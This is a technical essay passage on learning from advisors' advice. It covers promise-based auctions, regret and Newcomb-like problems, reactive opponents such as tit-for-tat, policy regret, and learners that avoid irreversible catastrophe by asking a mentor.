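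The auction draws on logical induction, an earlier theory in which simulated traders bet on mathematical claims and the market prices serve as probabilities. Someone who doubts a trader can give it a tiny stake and see whether its predictions come true. Advice about decisions can't be tested with so little at risk. In 2017, Garrabrant named this difficulty "untaken actions are not observable" in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. An agent that uses such a market to choose between 5 and 10 units of money can keep taking 5 because it never sees the result of taking 10. The auction makes the agent try 10 as soon as an advisor with enough wealth promises that amount.

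### What the learner is sure to earn

Suppose that in every round the learner can identify an option that pays at least some known amount. One possible advisor recommends that option and promises that amount. Its record never falls below zero, so the learner can reject it only a limited number of times. From some round onwards, the learner's estimate is therefore at least the guaranteed amount. Because the learner does not overestimate, its average reward must be at least that high too. A swindler therefore cannot keep taking money forever from a learner that could choose a sure payoff instead.

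A similar argument applies to payoffs that nobody can predict. In one example, the learner chooses each round between a known sum and a bet that pays a remote binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. Standard Bayesian decision theory assumes that the learner can compute the digit, however long that takes. A learner with limited computing power should treat the bet as worth 0.5, provided no method that it can run picks out rounds where the digits average something other than 0.5.

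If an advisor recommends the bet and promises slightly under 0.5, its record will rise in the long run. The small margin protects it from rejection after a run of bad luck. The learner must therefore come to expect at least 0.5 from such rounds. If the known sum alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, the learner eventually takes the bet in half of the rounds and the sum in the others, averaging 0.65, compared with 0.5 from always betting and 0.55 from always taking the sum. The same result holds for truly random payoffs whose averages the advisors can compute.

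Advisors can also specialise by promising a high reward on the one kind of case they understand and zero everywhere else, as Oesterheld explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2023). Suppose one medical advisor's recommendations are worth 0.8 for strong patients and 0.4 for frail ones, while another's are worth the reverse. If half the patients are strong and half are frail, either advisor alone would average 0.6, and EXP4 guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best single advisor. If both advisors make accurate promises, the auction picks the better one for each patient and the learner averages close to 0.8.

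### Two learners facing each other

When two such learners play a game against each other, each affects what the other's advisors deliver. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem" about the possible results. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves with a single fixed action, some pair of learners meets both requirements and settles arbitrarily close to that pattern.

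In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 0.6 and mutual defection pays each 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. A player can guarantee itself only 0.2. The theorem therefore allows two learners to cooperate almost all the time, even though each cares only about the current round.

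In the proof, both learners cooperate in, say, 90% of rounds and estimate 0.5. In the remaining rounds, one learner tests an action while the other does whatever hurts the first learner most. The learner tests an advisor who promises more than 0.5 only in those rounds, where the advisor can deliver at most 0.2. The advisor's record falls by more than 0.3 per test, so the learner may keep rejecting it.

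This shows that cooperation is compatible with the rule, but not that ordinary auctions will learn to cooperate. The proof also reveals a weakness in the coverage requirement, which a learner can meet without testing an advisor under typical conditions. In the proof, the learner tests advice to defect only when the other player is already punishing it. Oesterheld told Filan that two exact copies of an auction would learn to cooperate, but that the learners in his experiments generally learned to defect. Those experiments used fairly simple hypotheses that did not try to coordinate with each other.

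*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related way for learning agents to cooperate. The agents treat their own choices as evidence about what others will do, which lets them cooperate in ways that aren't possible for agents that consider only what their choices cause.

### The dispute over regret

Oesterheld and colleagues leave the rewards of untaken actions undefined partly because regret, which depends on those rewards, leads to odd advice when the environment can predict the learner.

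The simplest case is the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A safe option always pays 0.5. A risky option pays 1 if the learner's program chooses the safe option in that round, and 0 otherwise. A learner that takes the risky option therefore gets nothing, so it should take the safe one every time. The auction leads it to do so, because an advisor who recommends the safe option and promises 0.5 always keeps that promise, while one who promises any payoff above 0 for the risky option always breaks it.

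Minimizing regret leads to different choices. Whenever the learner takes the safe option, the risky one counts as worth 1. After 1,000 safe choices, the learner has earned 500, and its regret compared with "always take the risky option" is also 500. A learner that makes no random choices can reduce its average regret to 0.25 per round at best, by taking the risky option half the time, but it then earns 0.25 per round instead of 0.5.

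Defenders of regret can reply that the learner should randomise. EXP4 does so, and its guarantee holds as long as the environment cannot predict the individual random draws. Suppose the environment sets the risky payoff by running a separate copy of the learner's program with its own random draws. If the learner takes the risky option with probability 1/2, both options are worth 0.5 on average and its regret is zero. If it takes the risky option with probability 1/4, it earns more, 0.5625, but its regret rises to 0.1875. Randomising therefore makes low regret possible, but minimising regret doesn't lead the learner to the probability that earns the most.

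The learner may also face someone who penalises randomising. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each and has put $3 in each box she expects the buyer not to take. If she predicts correctly 75% of the time, a buyer loses $0.25 on average. A buyer can avoid this loss by tossing a coin to choose a box, but a seller who sees the buyer take out a coin could empty both boxes.

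Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise unpredictably in practice, so their objection to relying on it is mainly philosophical. Their stronger example lets the learner randomise freely. It is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has predicted the choice. If the learner takes option 1 with probability p, option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2 and option 2 pays p/4 more, so the learner's regret is p²/4.

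| Probability of option 1 | Value of option 1 | Value of option 2 | Learner's average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A learner that minimises regret always takes option 2 and gets the lowest reward in the table, a third of what it would get by always taking option 1. In another variant, both options give the same reward, 1/4 + p/2, so no policy has any regret, but a learner that always takes option 1 gets three times as much reward as one that never does.

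Philosophers disagree about the right choice in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists hold that the learner should take option 2, because the prediction is already made and option 2 yields more whatever the prediction was. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues show in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that a common family of learning methods, those that learn a value for each action, cannot settle on a policy if some other action would yield more given that policy. These methods therefore cannot settle on always taking option 1, because option 2 would then yield more.

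The auction avoids this only because the environment predicts each round separately. When the learner tests option 2, the environment predicts the test, so p is 0 in that round and option 2 gives a reward of 0.25. If the environment instead responded to the learner's habits, a rare test of option 2 would give a reward of nearly 1. An advisor could promise that reward and deliver it, and the auction would draw the learner towards option 2 as well.

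Another response is to keep regret but compare whole policies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines regret against the best policy available to someone who knows the true environment. If each policy is scored by the reward the environment would give a learner that followed it, always taking option 1 has no regret. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that evaluates policies this way. In their Newcomb problem, a clear box always holds $1, and a closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the clear box. The agent correctly takes only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. But they gave the agent the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

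This dispute matters little for the doctor with two AI systems. The probability that the doctor will operate does not affect a patient's aneurysm, so regret remains a reasonable standard. The objection is serious when the learner faces a negotiator, a competitor or another program that can anticipate its choices.

### Optimism without promises

The optimistic rules described earlier also make a learner try whichever advisor might be best, but they don't rely on promises. The best-known one, the upper-confidence-bound rule, sets an advisor's upper limit at its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. A common bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has tested that advisor.

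Suppose after ten rounds the learner has tested B once and received nothing, and has tested A nine times and received 0.5 each time. B's upper limit is 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, and A's is 0.5 + 0.72 = 1.22. B's is higher, so the learner tests B again, whereas the greedy learner would have stayed with A. As with C's retests in the auction, tests of a poor advisor become rarer over time, and their total number grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

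The two rules treat modest advisors differently. If D's recommendations are worth 0.6 but D promises only 0.4, a reliable rival that bids 0.5 will always win the auction. The learner doesn't have to test D, because D never promises more than the learner already expects. An upper-confidence-bound rule would test D anyway and discover its value. The auction can compensate only if another advisor makes the same recommendations and promises more. The auction therefore suits a large and varied set of advisors better than a small panel that includes a modest expert.

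Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, apply optimism to complete theories of how the world works. Their learner starts with a finite list of theories, picks the one under which it could earn the most reward, and follows the best plan for that theory until an observation contradicts the theory. It then crosses that theory off and repeats the process with the remaining theories.

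If no observation ever contradicts the chosen theory, the learner receives all the reward the theory predicted. This is at least as much as the best plan could earn in the real world, because the true theory was also on the list and predicted no more. In a world without chance, the learner therefore behaves optimally from some point on, even if it still believes a false theory.

Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of mistakes. Let γ be the discount factor, the value now of one unit of reward in the next step. For m theories, the learner's prospects fall more than ε short of the best possible in at most m × ln(ε(1 − γ))/(γ − 1) steps. With ten theories, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is about 460 steps. When chance plays a part, the learner drops any theory that makes the observed history much less likely than the best-fitting theory does, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

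In a world without chance, this learner would dismiss C permanently after one test, whereas the auction keeps testing C forever. The learner also plans many steps ahead, but its guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list. The auction doesn't require its advisors to describe the world at all, and its guarantees hold even if every advisor is often wrong.

Aryal and colleagues take the opposite approach and have their agent plan for the worst case. In one experiment, option 1 pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and option 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process resets both probabilities every round. The agent always takes option 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would not switch even if option 1 repeatedly did better. Under the auction, an advisor who recommended option 1 and kept promises of 0.6 could persuade the learner to switch.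 The learner would gain while the promises held, but lose if the process lowered option 1's probability after the switch.

### How long the long run is

The theorems describe what happens eventually, but they don't limit how long good behaviour takes to appear. Oesterheld told Filan that the speed depends on how soon a good hypothesis gets money and how much the learner tests bad ones.

The delay can be enormous. Suppose every advisor starts with nothing, the allowance is 1/(n × i²), and an established advisor reliably delivers 0.5. A better advisor needs more than 0.5 in wealth before it can win. It has enough after 4 rounds if it is second on the list, and after 51 if it is third. The fifth advisor needs about 150,000 rounds, and the tenth needs more than 10²¹. This allowance is enough to prove that a suitable learner exists, but it is too slow to use in practice with ten advisors.

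With a short list, the learner can give every advisor some wealth at the start. Oesterheld suggested 100 units each when he described the auction to Filan. Good advisors can then survive long runs of bad luck, but so can bad ones. With 100 units, C would win 199 times before D outbid it, even without an allowance, and the learner would get about 40 units less reward than by following D. A starting wealth of 1 limits C to a single test but gives an unlucky newcomer very little protection.

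The learner never entirely stops making poor choices, because it must keep testing advisors that have failed before, but it makes them in a shrinking share of rounds. Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that if one hypothesis is "a complete disaster", the learner will still follow it every once in a while. The theory assumes that no round's reward can be below 0, so it doesn't cover a test that ends the game. It also considers only the current round's reward, so it doesn't account for the later benefits of advice that lowers reward now.

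### Advisors who keep their promises and then break them

Oesterheld and colleagues do not work out what happens when an advisor starts giving bad advice after a long period of giving good advice. The answer below is an inference from the auction's rules.

An advisor that promises 0.75 and delivers 0.75 builds up no wealth, whether it does so 10 times or 1,000 times, because it pays out exactly what it receives. Suppose it started with 1 unit and then stops delivering anything, while D still offers a reliable 0.6. Leaving the allowance aside, it can win once more with a bid of 0.61, which leaves it with 0.39, and D then takes over. A learner that relied on plain averages would react far more slowly. After 1,000 rounds at 0.75, the advisor's average would stay above 0.6 for almost 250 bad rounds.

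An advisor can build up trust by promising less than it delivers. If it promises 0.65 and delivers 0.75 for 100 rounds, its wealth grows from 1 to 11. It can then bid 0.61 and deliver nothing for 18 rounds before D outbids it. Compared with following D, the learner loses 10.8 in those 18 rounds but had already gained 15 in the first 100. Competition also limits this strategy, because if another advisor offers the same recommendations and promises the full 0.75, it wins the auctions and the first advisor earns nothing.

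By the same reasoning, an advisor's winning bids over its whole career can exceed the rewards it brings by no more than its starting wealth plus its allowance. Each winning bid is at least as high as the runner-up's, so the learner's total loss from following any one advisor, compared with what the runners-up bid, cannot exceed that same sum, no matter when the advisor starts giving bad advice.

How much harm this protection prevents depends on the reward scale. If 0 stands for a dead patient and 1 for a healthy one, a starting wealth of 1 lets a newcomer with no record win one auction with a high promise and cause one death. Starting newcomers at zero only delays this, because the allowance eventually gives every advisor enough wealth to make such a bid.

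## Advisors who must be followed for a while before they can be judged

EXP4 and the auction score advice one round at a time, which can mislead a learner in a reactive environment, where actions affect later rewards. In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, De Farias and Megiddo contrast a driver with an airline. A driver who tries a new route has almost no effect on tomorrow's traffic, but an airline that changes its fares can change what the whole market charges. The airline's first-day revenue is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the advice it followed.

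### Tit-for-tat

The usual example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The learner's payoffs in each round are as follows.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 5 | 1 |

As in the earlier version of the game, defecting earns more in any single round. Now suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. One advisor always recommends cooperating and another always recommends defecting. Over 100 rounds, following the first earns 300, while following the second earns 104, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99.

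Ordinary regret ranks the worse of these two advisors higher because it holds the opponent's moves fixed. If a learner always cooperates, the opponent cooperates 100 times and the learner earns 300. Defecting against those same moves would have earned 500, so the learner's regret is 200. A learner that always defects has no regret, because no other choice would have earned more against the moves it faced. A no-regret rule such as EXP4 therefore learns to defect.

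Short tests also mislead the learner, because in the first round of a test the opponent is still responding to what the learner did under the previous advisor. A learner that switches from defecting to cooperating gets 0 in the first round and 3 in each later round, while one that switches from cooperating to defecting gets 5 and then 1.

| Rounds in the test | Average from cooperating | Average from defecting |
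|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The better advisor outperforms the other only if the test lasts at least four rounds. Against a more suspicious opponent, the test might need to last forty, and the learner does not know the number in advance.

### The strategic experts algorithm

In *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, de Farias and Megiddo proposed solving this problem by making the tests longer and longer. Their "strategic experts algorithm" divides time into phases, and the learner follows one advisor throughout each phase.

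1. In phase i, the learner picks an advisor at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise it picks the advisor with the highest average reward so far.
2. It follows that advisor for one round the first time it picks it, two rounds the second time, three the third time, and so on.
3. It updates that advisor's average with the rewards it received. The other advisors' averages stay the same.

The treatment mentioned earlier works only if a doctor keeps to it for ten rounds. If other advisors' phases always come between tests of the advisor who recommends it, that advisor fails the first nine tests, which take 45 rounds in total, and succeeds in the tenth.

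De Farias and Megiddo prove two guarantees. The first, which needs no assumptions, is that in the long run the learner's average reward is at least as high as the average any advisor achieved in the phases when the learner followed it. This guarantee is modest, since an advisor may have done badly only because of what the learner did beforehand.

The second guarantee is that the learner does as well as if it had followed the best advisor from the start. It requires the opponent to be "flexible", meaning that the effects of past actions wear off. After any history, the expected average payoff from following an advisor for the next s rounds must be within c/s^τ of a fixed value, where c is a constant and τ (tau) is above 1/4. Tit-for-tat easily qualifies because, whatever the learner did before, its average payoff from cooperating for s rounds is within 3/s of 3.

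De Farias and Megiddo describe an opponent who is not flexible. He plays a coin-matching game at random, but becomes predictable and easy to beat if the learner's opening moves match a secret sequence. An advisor who happens to recommend that sequence would win every later round. If the sequence is 20 moves long, the learner has only one attempt to guess it, with about one chance in a million of succeeding.

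Even against tit-for-tat, the original algorithm can be very slow. Suppose the learner tries the defecting advisor first. That advisor's average falls towards 1, but the untested cooperating advisor starts at 0, so the learner tries it only when exploring. If each of these tests follows a defection, the cooperating advisor's average is 0 after one test, 1 after two and 1.5 after three, when it exceeds the defecting advisor's. Because exploration becomes rarer, the expected number of tests reaches three only after 616 phases. By then the learner has played nearly 190,000 rounds and defected in almost all of them.

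In their later paper, de Farias and Megiddo let the chance of exploring fall more slowly. If it is 1/√i, the same calculation gives 18 phases and about 126 rounds. They also consider learners that do all their exploring first, and so miss later changes in the environment, and learners that explore at a constant rate, which can detect those changes but continually lose reward to exploration. Phases of a fixed length L need fewer tests when there are many advisors, but the guarantee then falls short by up to c/L^τ. For tit-for-tat and ten-round phases, the guaranteed average is 2.7 instead of 3.

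### Follow or Explore

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, extended the idea to an infinite list of advisors and worked out how fast the learner improves. Their method, "Follow or Explore", gives each advisor a starting weight. In phase t, the learner explores with probability t^(−1/4), picking an advisor at random according to these weights. Otherwise it adds random noise to the advisors' estimated results, so that an opponent cannot exploit its choice, and follows the advisor that then scores best. It estimates results only from the exploratory phases, dividing by the probability of the choice as EXP4 does. Phase length grows only as t^(1/16), and an advisor with starting weight w joins in phase (1/w)^16.

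After T rounds, the learner's average loss exceeds any given advisor's by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/10). Halving that gap can take 1,024 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times as many for EXP4. Poland and Hutter note that other settings improve the rate to nearly T^(−1/3), at which halving the gap takes about 8 times as many rounds, but lengthen the initial delay for advisors with low weights.

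If the list contains every possible computer program, the learner eventually does as well as any computable strategy, but this takes a very long time. An advisor with a weight of 1/2 joins in phase 65,536, and tests grow to four rounds only after about 4.3 billion phases. Poland and Hutter consider their bounds irrelevant in practice except for small sets of advisors, and call the method "too defensive" because it spends so much time retesting advisors already found to be bad.

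The comparison is also with how each advisor would have done from the learner's position, rather than alone from the beginning. The two match if the best advisor can always restore good conditions within a fixed number of rounds, but differ if recovery takes longer the later the mistake occurs. In an example where a learner in trouble at round t needs t good rounds in a row to recover, Follow or Explore almost surely ends up stuck.

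A faster variant of Follow or Explore did better in simulations. In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, Poland and Hutter (2005) gave it 16 simple advisors, each a table of responses to the previous round, and ran it for 20,000 rounds. It learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and with stricter opponents that cooperate only after two or three cooperative moves in a row. A Bayesian agent that planned about eight moves ahead learned much faster, but never discovered that three cooperative moves in a row would get the strictest opponent to cooperate. When two copies of Follow or Explore played each other, they usually ended up defecting.

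Patience was not always an advantage. In the game of Chicken, each player does best if the other gives way. The Bayesian agent usually made Follow or Explore give way because it settled on an aggressive pattern first. But the Bayesian agent gave way to a stubborn opponent that yields only after three aggressive moves in a row, while Follow or Explore held out and won.

### Policy regret

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposed policy regret, a measure of regret that accounts for the opponent's reactions. It is the reward the learner would have earned by taking the best single action from the start, with the opponent responding to that action throughout, minus the reward the learner did earn. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, policy regret reverses the earlier ranking.

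| Learner | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |

Arora and colleagues prove that no learning rule can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. Suppose the learner chooses a certain action first with probability p. If it does, the opponent gives a reward of 0 in every later round, and otherwise a reward of 1. Over T rounds, the learner loses about pT on average compared with starting differently. Randomising does not solve this, because at least one of the K actions must have a probability of 1/K or more of being chosen first. Ordinary regret is zero in this example, since all actions earn the same reward within any one round.

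Low policy regret becomes possible if the opponent responds only to the learner's last m actions. The learner repeats each action for a block of b rounds, then gives the block's average reward to an ordinary rule such as EXP4 as if it came from a single round. If the ordinary rule's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), policy regret is at most

b × R(T/b) + Tm/b + b.

The first term is the ordinary rule's regret, with each mistake now lasting b rounds. The second covers the first m rounds of each block, when the opponent is still responding to earlier actions, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end.

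Tit-for-tat has m = 1. Using EXP4's regret bound from earlier and blocks of 25 rounds, a learner is guaranteed an expected average payoff of at least 2.37 per round over 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, with blocks of 100, the guaranteed minimum is 2.87. The best block length grows roughly as T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3).

Seeing only the chosen action's outcome is a bigger handicap when the environment reacts to the learner than when it doesn't. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) studies a learner that is penalized whenever it changes its action. Under full feedback, the learner can keep policy regret to the order of √T, but under bandit feedback the best possible rate is T^(2/3), apart from slowly growing factors. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, before constants.

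*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that a learner cannot always keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low. The same conflict arises against tit-for-tat, because the cooperation needed for low policy regret adds at least 1 to ordinary regret with each move. The paper finds that the conflict disappears when both players use no-regret rules that respond only slightly to any few moves. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players still learn to defect, and neither has policy regret because a few cooperative moves would barely change what the other does.

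Later work studies opponents that are easier to learn about. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) considers games in which actions also change a shared situation. Even an opponent with limited memory can take too long to learn about if the learner has a vast number of strategies to compare. Nguyen-Tang and Arora achieve policy regret of order √T when the opponent responds similarly to similar strategies, so that testing one also gives information about others. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) compares the learner with fixed actions and also with strategies that can react to past events, as a real advisor's recommendations usually do.

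### Advisors that learn only when followed

An advisor may also change because of the test. Suppose Advisor E is an AI system that trains on the results of its own recommendations. Each recommendation is worth 0.3 for the first 50 rounds in which the learner follows E and 0.9 after that, so a learner that drops E early stops it from improving. A rival reliably delivers 0.6 per round. Over 1,000 rounds, following E would yield 870 and following the rival 600. But E would average only 0.3 in a 50-round trial, and its average would not exceed 0.6 until after round 100.

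Singla, Hassani and Krause (2017), in *Learning to Use Learners' Advice*, study this problem using the example of a website that picks discount offers from several marketplaces, each still learning what customers want. They measure the learner's regret against the best advisor after full training. If advisors learn directly from the results and the learner can't coordinate with them, no rule can guarantee that average regret falls to zero, even with only two advisors and a learner that sees the reward every action would have earned. The learner's choices determine which rounds an advisor learns from, and gaps in that experience can leave the advisor recommending the wrong action.

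LEARNEXP sometimes withholds the result from the advisor the learner has just followed. Suppose there are two advisors and each is to learn from 5% of rounds. In a round where the learner has an 80% chance of following an advisor, if it follows that advisor, it passes on the result with probability 6.25%. In a round where the chance is 5%, it always passes on the result. Every round is then equally likely to be in an advisor's sample, though the sample is much smaller. If the advisors cope well with sparse results and their own regret grows as √T, the learner's regret grows as T^(2/3).

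Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016) found a similar obstacle in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*. In general, a learner can do badly even if one of its advisors would have had almost no regret alone. In their method, the advisors learn from rewards divided by the probability of the choice, like EXP4's credits. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (2020) points out that advisors must then tolerate wide swings in the rewards they receive. Its alternative, for environments with stable average rewards, starts with a stated limit on each advisor's regret, which describes how fast the advisor is supposed to learn, and drops advisors whose results break that limit.

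Researchers now apply these ideas to AI agents in training. In *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025), a selector follows one agent for a whole episode, then uses the results to revise its choice and train the agents. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) instead lets the chosen algorithm act for one step at a time and starts from a prior belief about which environments are likely.

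### The cost of a longer test

Longer tests are fairer to advisors whose advice takes time to work, but they keep the learner following bad advisors for longer. In the slow run of the strategic experts algorithm described above, the learner had followed the defecting advisor in 613 phases by the time it learned to cooperate. The next time it explores that advisor, it must defect for 614 rounds, earning 618 points instead of the 1,842 it would have earned by cooperating.

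Ending a test at the first poor result would limit the damage, but against tit-for-tat it would eliminate the wrong advisor. When the learner switches advisors, the cooperating advisor's test starts with a reward of 0, while the defecting advisor's starts with 5.

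## When following bad advice cannot be undone

Every learner so far could recover from a bad test by doing better in later rounds, but some actions make recovery impossible. Suppose two advisors recommend different actions that nobody has tried. One action brings a high reward in every later round and the other a low one, whatever the learner does afterwards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

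No learning rule can guarantee a good result when a bad action cannot be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why with two possible worlds. In one, action A gives a reward of 1 each round, and action B leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, A and B swap roles. The two worlds look the same until the learner acts, so any rule that does well in one does badly in the other, and choosing by coin toss gives a 50% chance of ending up in the zero-reward state in either world. Ordinary regret barely reflects this loss, as with Arora and colleagues' opponent, which made all later rewards depend on the learner's first action.

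Smaller risks build up when the learner repeats them. If each test carries a 1% chance of ruin, the learner has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 tests and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. In the auction described earlier, the learner tested the overpromising Advisor C 18 times in a million rounds and lost only 3.6 units of reward by doing so. With a 1% chance of ruin per test, those 18 tests would have given the learner a 17% chance of being ruined. Because retesting never stops in the auction, the learner would be certain to be ruined eventually.

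### Why enough exploration ends in ruin

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a careful learner cannot explore slowly, survive, and still find the best way to behave if it has to succeed in every environment that a computer could simulate. The paper's standard of success is asymptotic optimality, which means that in the long run the learner must do about as well as anyone could from its current position. This sounds undemanding, since even a learner in Hell meets the standard if nobody could do better from there.

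Suppose the learner gives up on some action after 100 attempts. In another possible world, those 100 attempts go exactly the same way, but the 101st brings the highest possible reward forever. The learner's observations fit both worlds, so if it gives up, it would fail in the second. To succeed in both, it must keep trying the action for as long as the opportunity recurs. The same argument applies to any finite plan, unless the learner is already getting nearly the highest possible reward forever.

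Some of those plans are dangerous. If the learner keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, and each attempt succeeds with at least some fixed probability, it will eventually destroy itself. It survives only if the opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues call this loss of opportunities incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself. Under a looser standard, which allows mistakes in a shrinking share of rounds, the learner survives only if the opportunities become rare.

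One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

A learner can also decide that it has explored enough. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action may start giving a reward of 1 from some unknown round onwards, but the learner thinks there is a 50% chance that it never will. At the start, one test is worthwhile because it raises the learner's expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59 per round, with later rewards counted for less. If the learner tries the second action in round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that this action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another test would lower the expected reward to at most 0.46, so the learner stops testing for good. Stopping is sensible, but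 it protects the learner only if its initial beliefs about the danger were reasonable.

### Asking instead of testing

A learner can avoid the dilemma if it can find out about an action without taking it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the learner a trusted mentor. In each round, the learner sees a case and either acts alone or first asks the mentor for the right action and then takes it. For example, an AI surgeon might ask a human surgeon.

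A round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of its payoffs. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in real life we can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

The learner aims for both its total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help to fall to zero as the number of rounds T grows. The regret goal is much harder to meet than the usual no-regret standard. An average extra risk of 1% per round would seem acceptable for an ordinary learning rule, but over 10,000 rounds it would make catastrophe practically certain.

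In general, these goals are incompatible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the learner asks in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the maximum. In that case, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

Suppose each case is a number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, which a learner can't infer from the other sections. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section, but the risk that it is fatal rises to 0.005% in the middle. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 questions can find out the safe action in at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess in about 900,000 rounds. It guesses wrong in about half of those, with an average risk of 0.0025%, which makes its chance of surviving about 1 in 77,000.

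The learner can succeed if the mentor's rule comes from a known family that is simple enough to be learned if mistakes were harmless. "Operate if the aneurysm is wider than some cutoff" is such a family, because each answer from the mentor narrows the range where the cutoff could be. An opponent who chose every patient could still pick sizes ever closer to the cutoff. For families with this weakness, the general guarantee requires cases to be somewhat random and not too concentrated.

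The learner must also be able to apply what it knows about one case to similar cases, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell call "local generalization". This assumes that if the mentor would take an action for one patient, taking it for another raises the risk by at most L times the distance between them, where L is a constant and the distance measures how much the patients differ. Without an assumption like this, a single departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, and the learner could not avoid every departure.

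The learner then follows these steps in each round.

1. It gives every rule in the family a weight and picks one at random according to the weights, much as EXP4 does with advisors. The chosen rule proposes an action.
2. It looks for a similar past case in which it asked the mentor and the mentor took that same action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores the case.
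4. In a few rounds chosen at random, it asks the mentor anyway and lowers the weights of the rules that got the answer wrong.

The weights limit how often the learner departs from the mentor's choice, and the check for similar cases limits the harm each time. Suppose a single number describes each case and L is 1. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the learner departs from the mentor's choice about 100 times over a million rounds. Each departure adds at most 0.01% to the risk, for a total of at most about 1%. The learner asks roughly 100,000 questions. Over more rounds, both the total risk and the share of rounds with questions shrink.

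### From survival to high reward

A surgeon who never operates avoids every surgical disaster but helps no patients. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the method to learners that must also earn a high reward while their actions permanently change the situation. They compare a mentor and a learner who start from the same position and then act separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell, the learner's regret includes the difference in reward in every later round.

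Their proof has three steps, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. They start with any rule that learns to predict the mentor's choices when it sees the right answer every round. They make it ask in only a random share of rounds and learn from those. If it asks in one round out of ten, the limit on its mistakes becomes at most about ten times as large.
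2. They add the check for similar cases. This turns a rule that makes few mistakes into one that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
3. They prove that any rule which reliably avoids catastrophe in this way also earns nearly as much as the mentor, with no further changes.

The last step works because the learner's guarantee covers every definition of "catastrophe" that allows local generalization. Avoiding disaster in one particular environment doesn't by itself guarantee a high reward there. The guarantee is this broad because the learner never sees payoffs, so it behaves the same whatever they are. One definition it covers is leaving the path that the mentor would have followed to high rewards. If the learner's total extra risk of leaving that path is 3% over a million rounds, it loses at most about 30,000 rounds' worth of reward on average. The regret per round still falls to zero as T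 grows.

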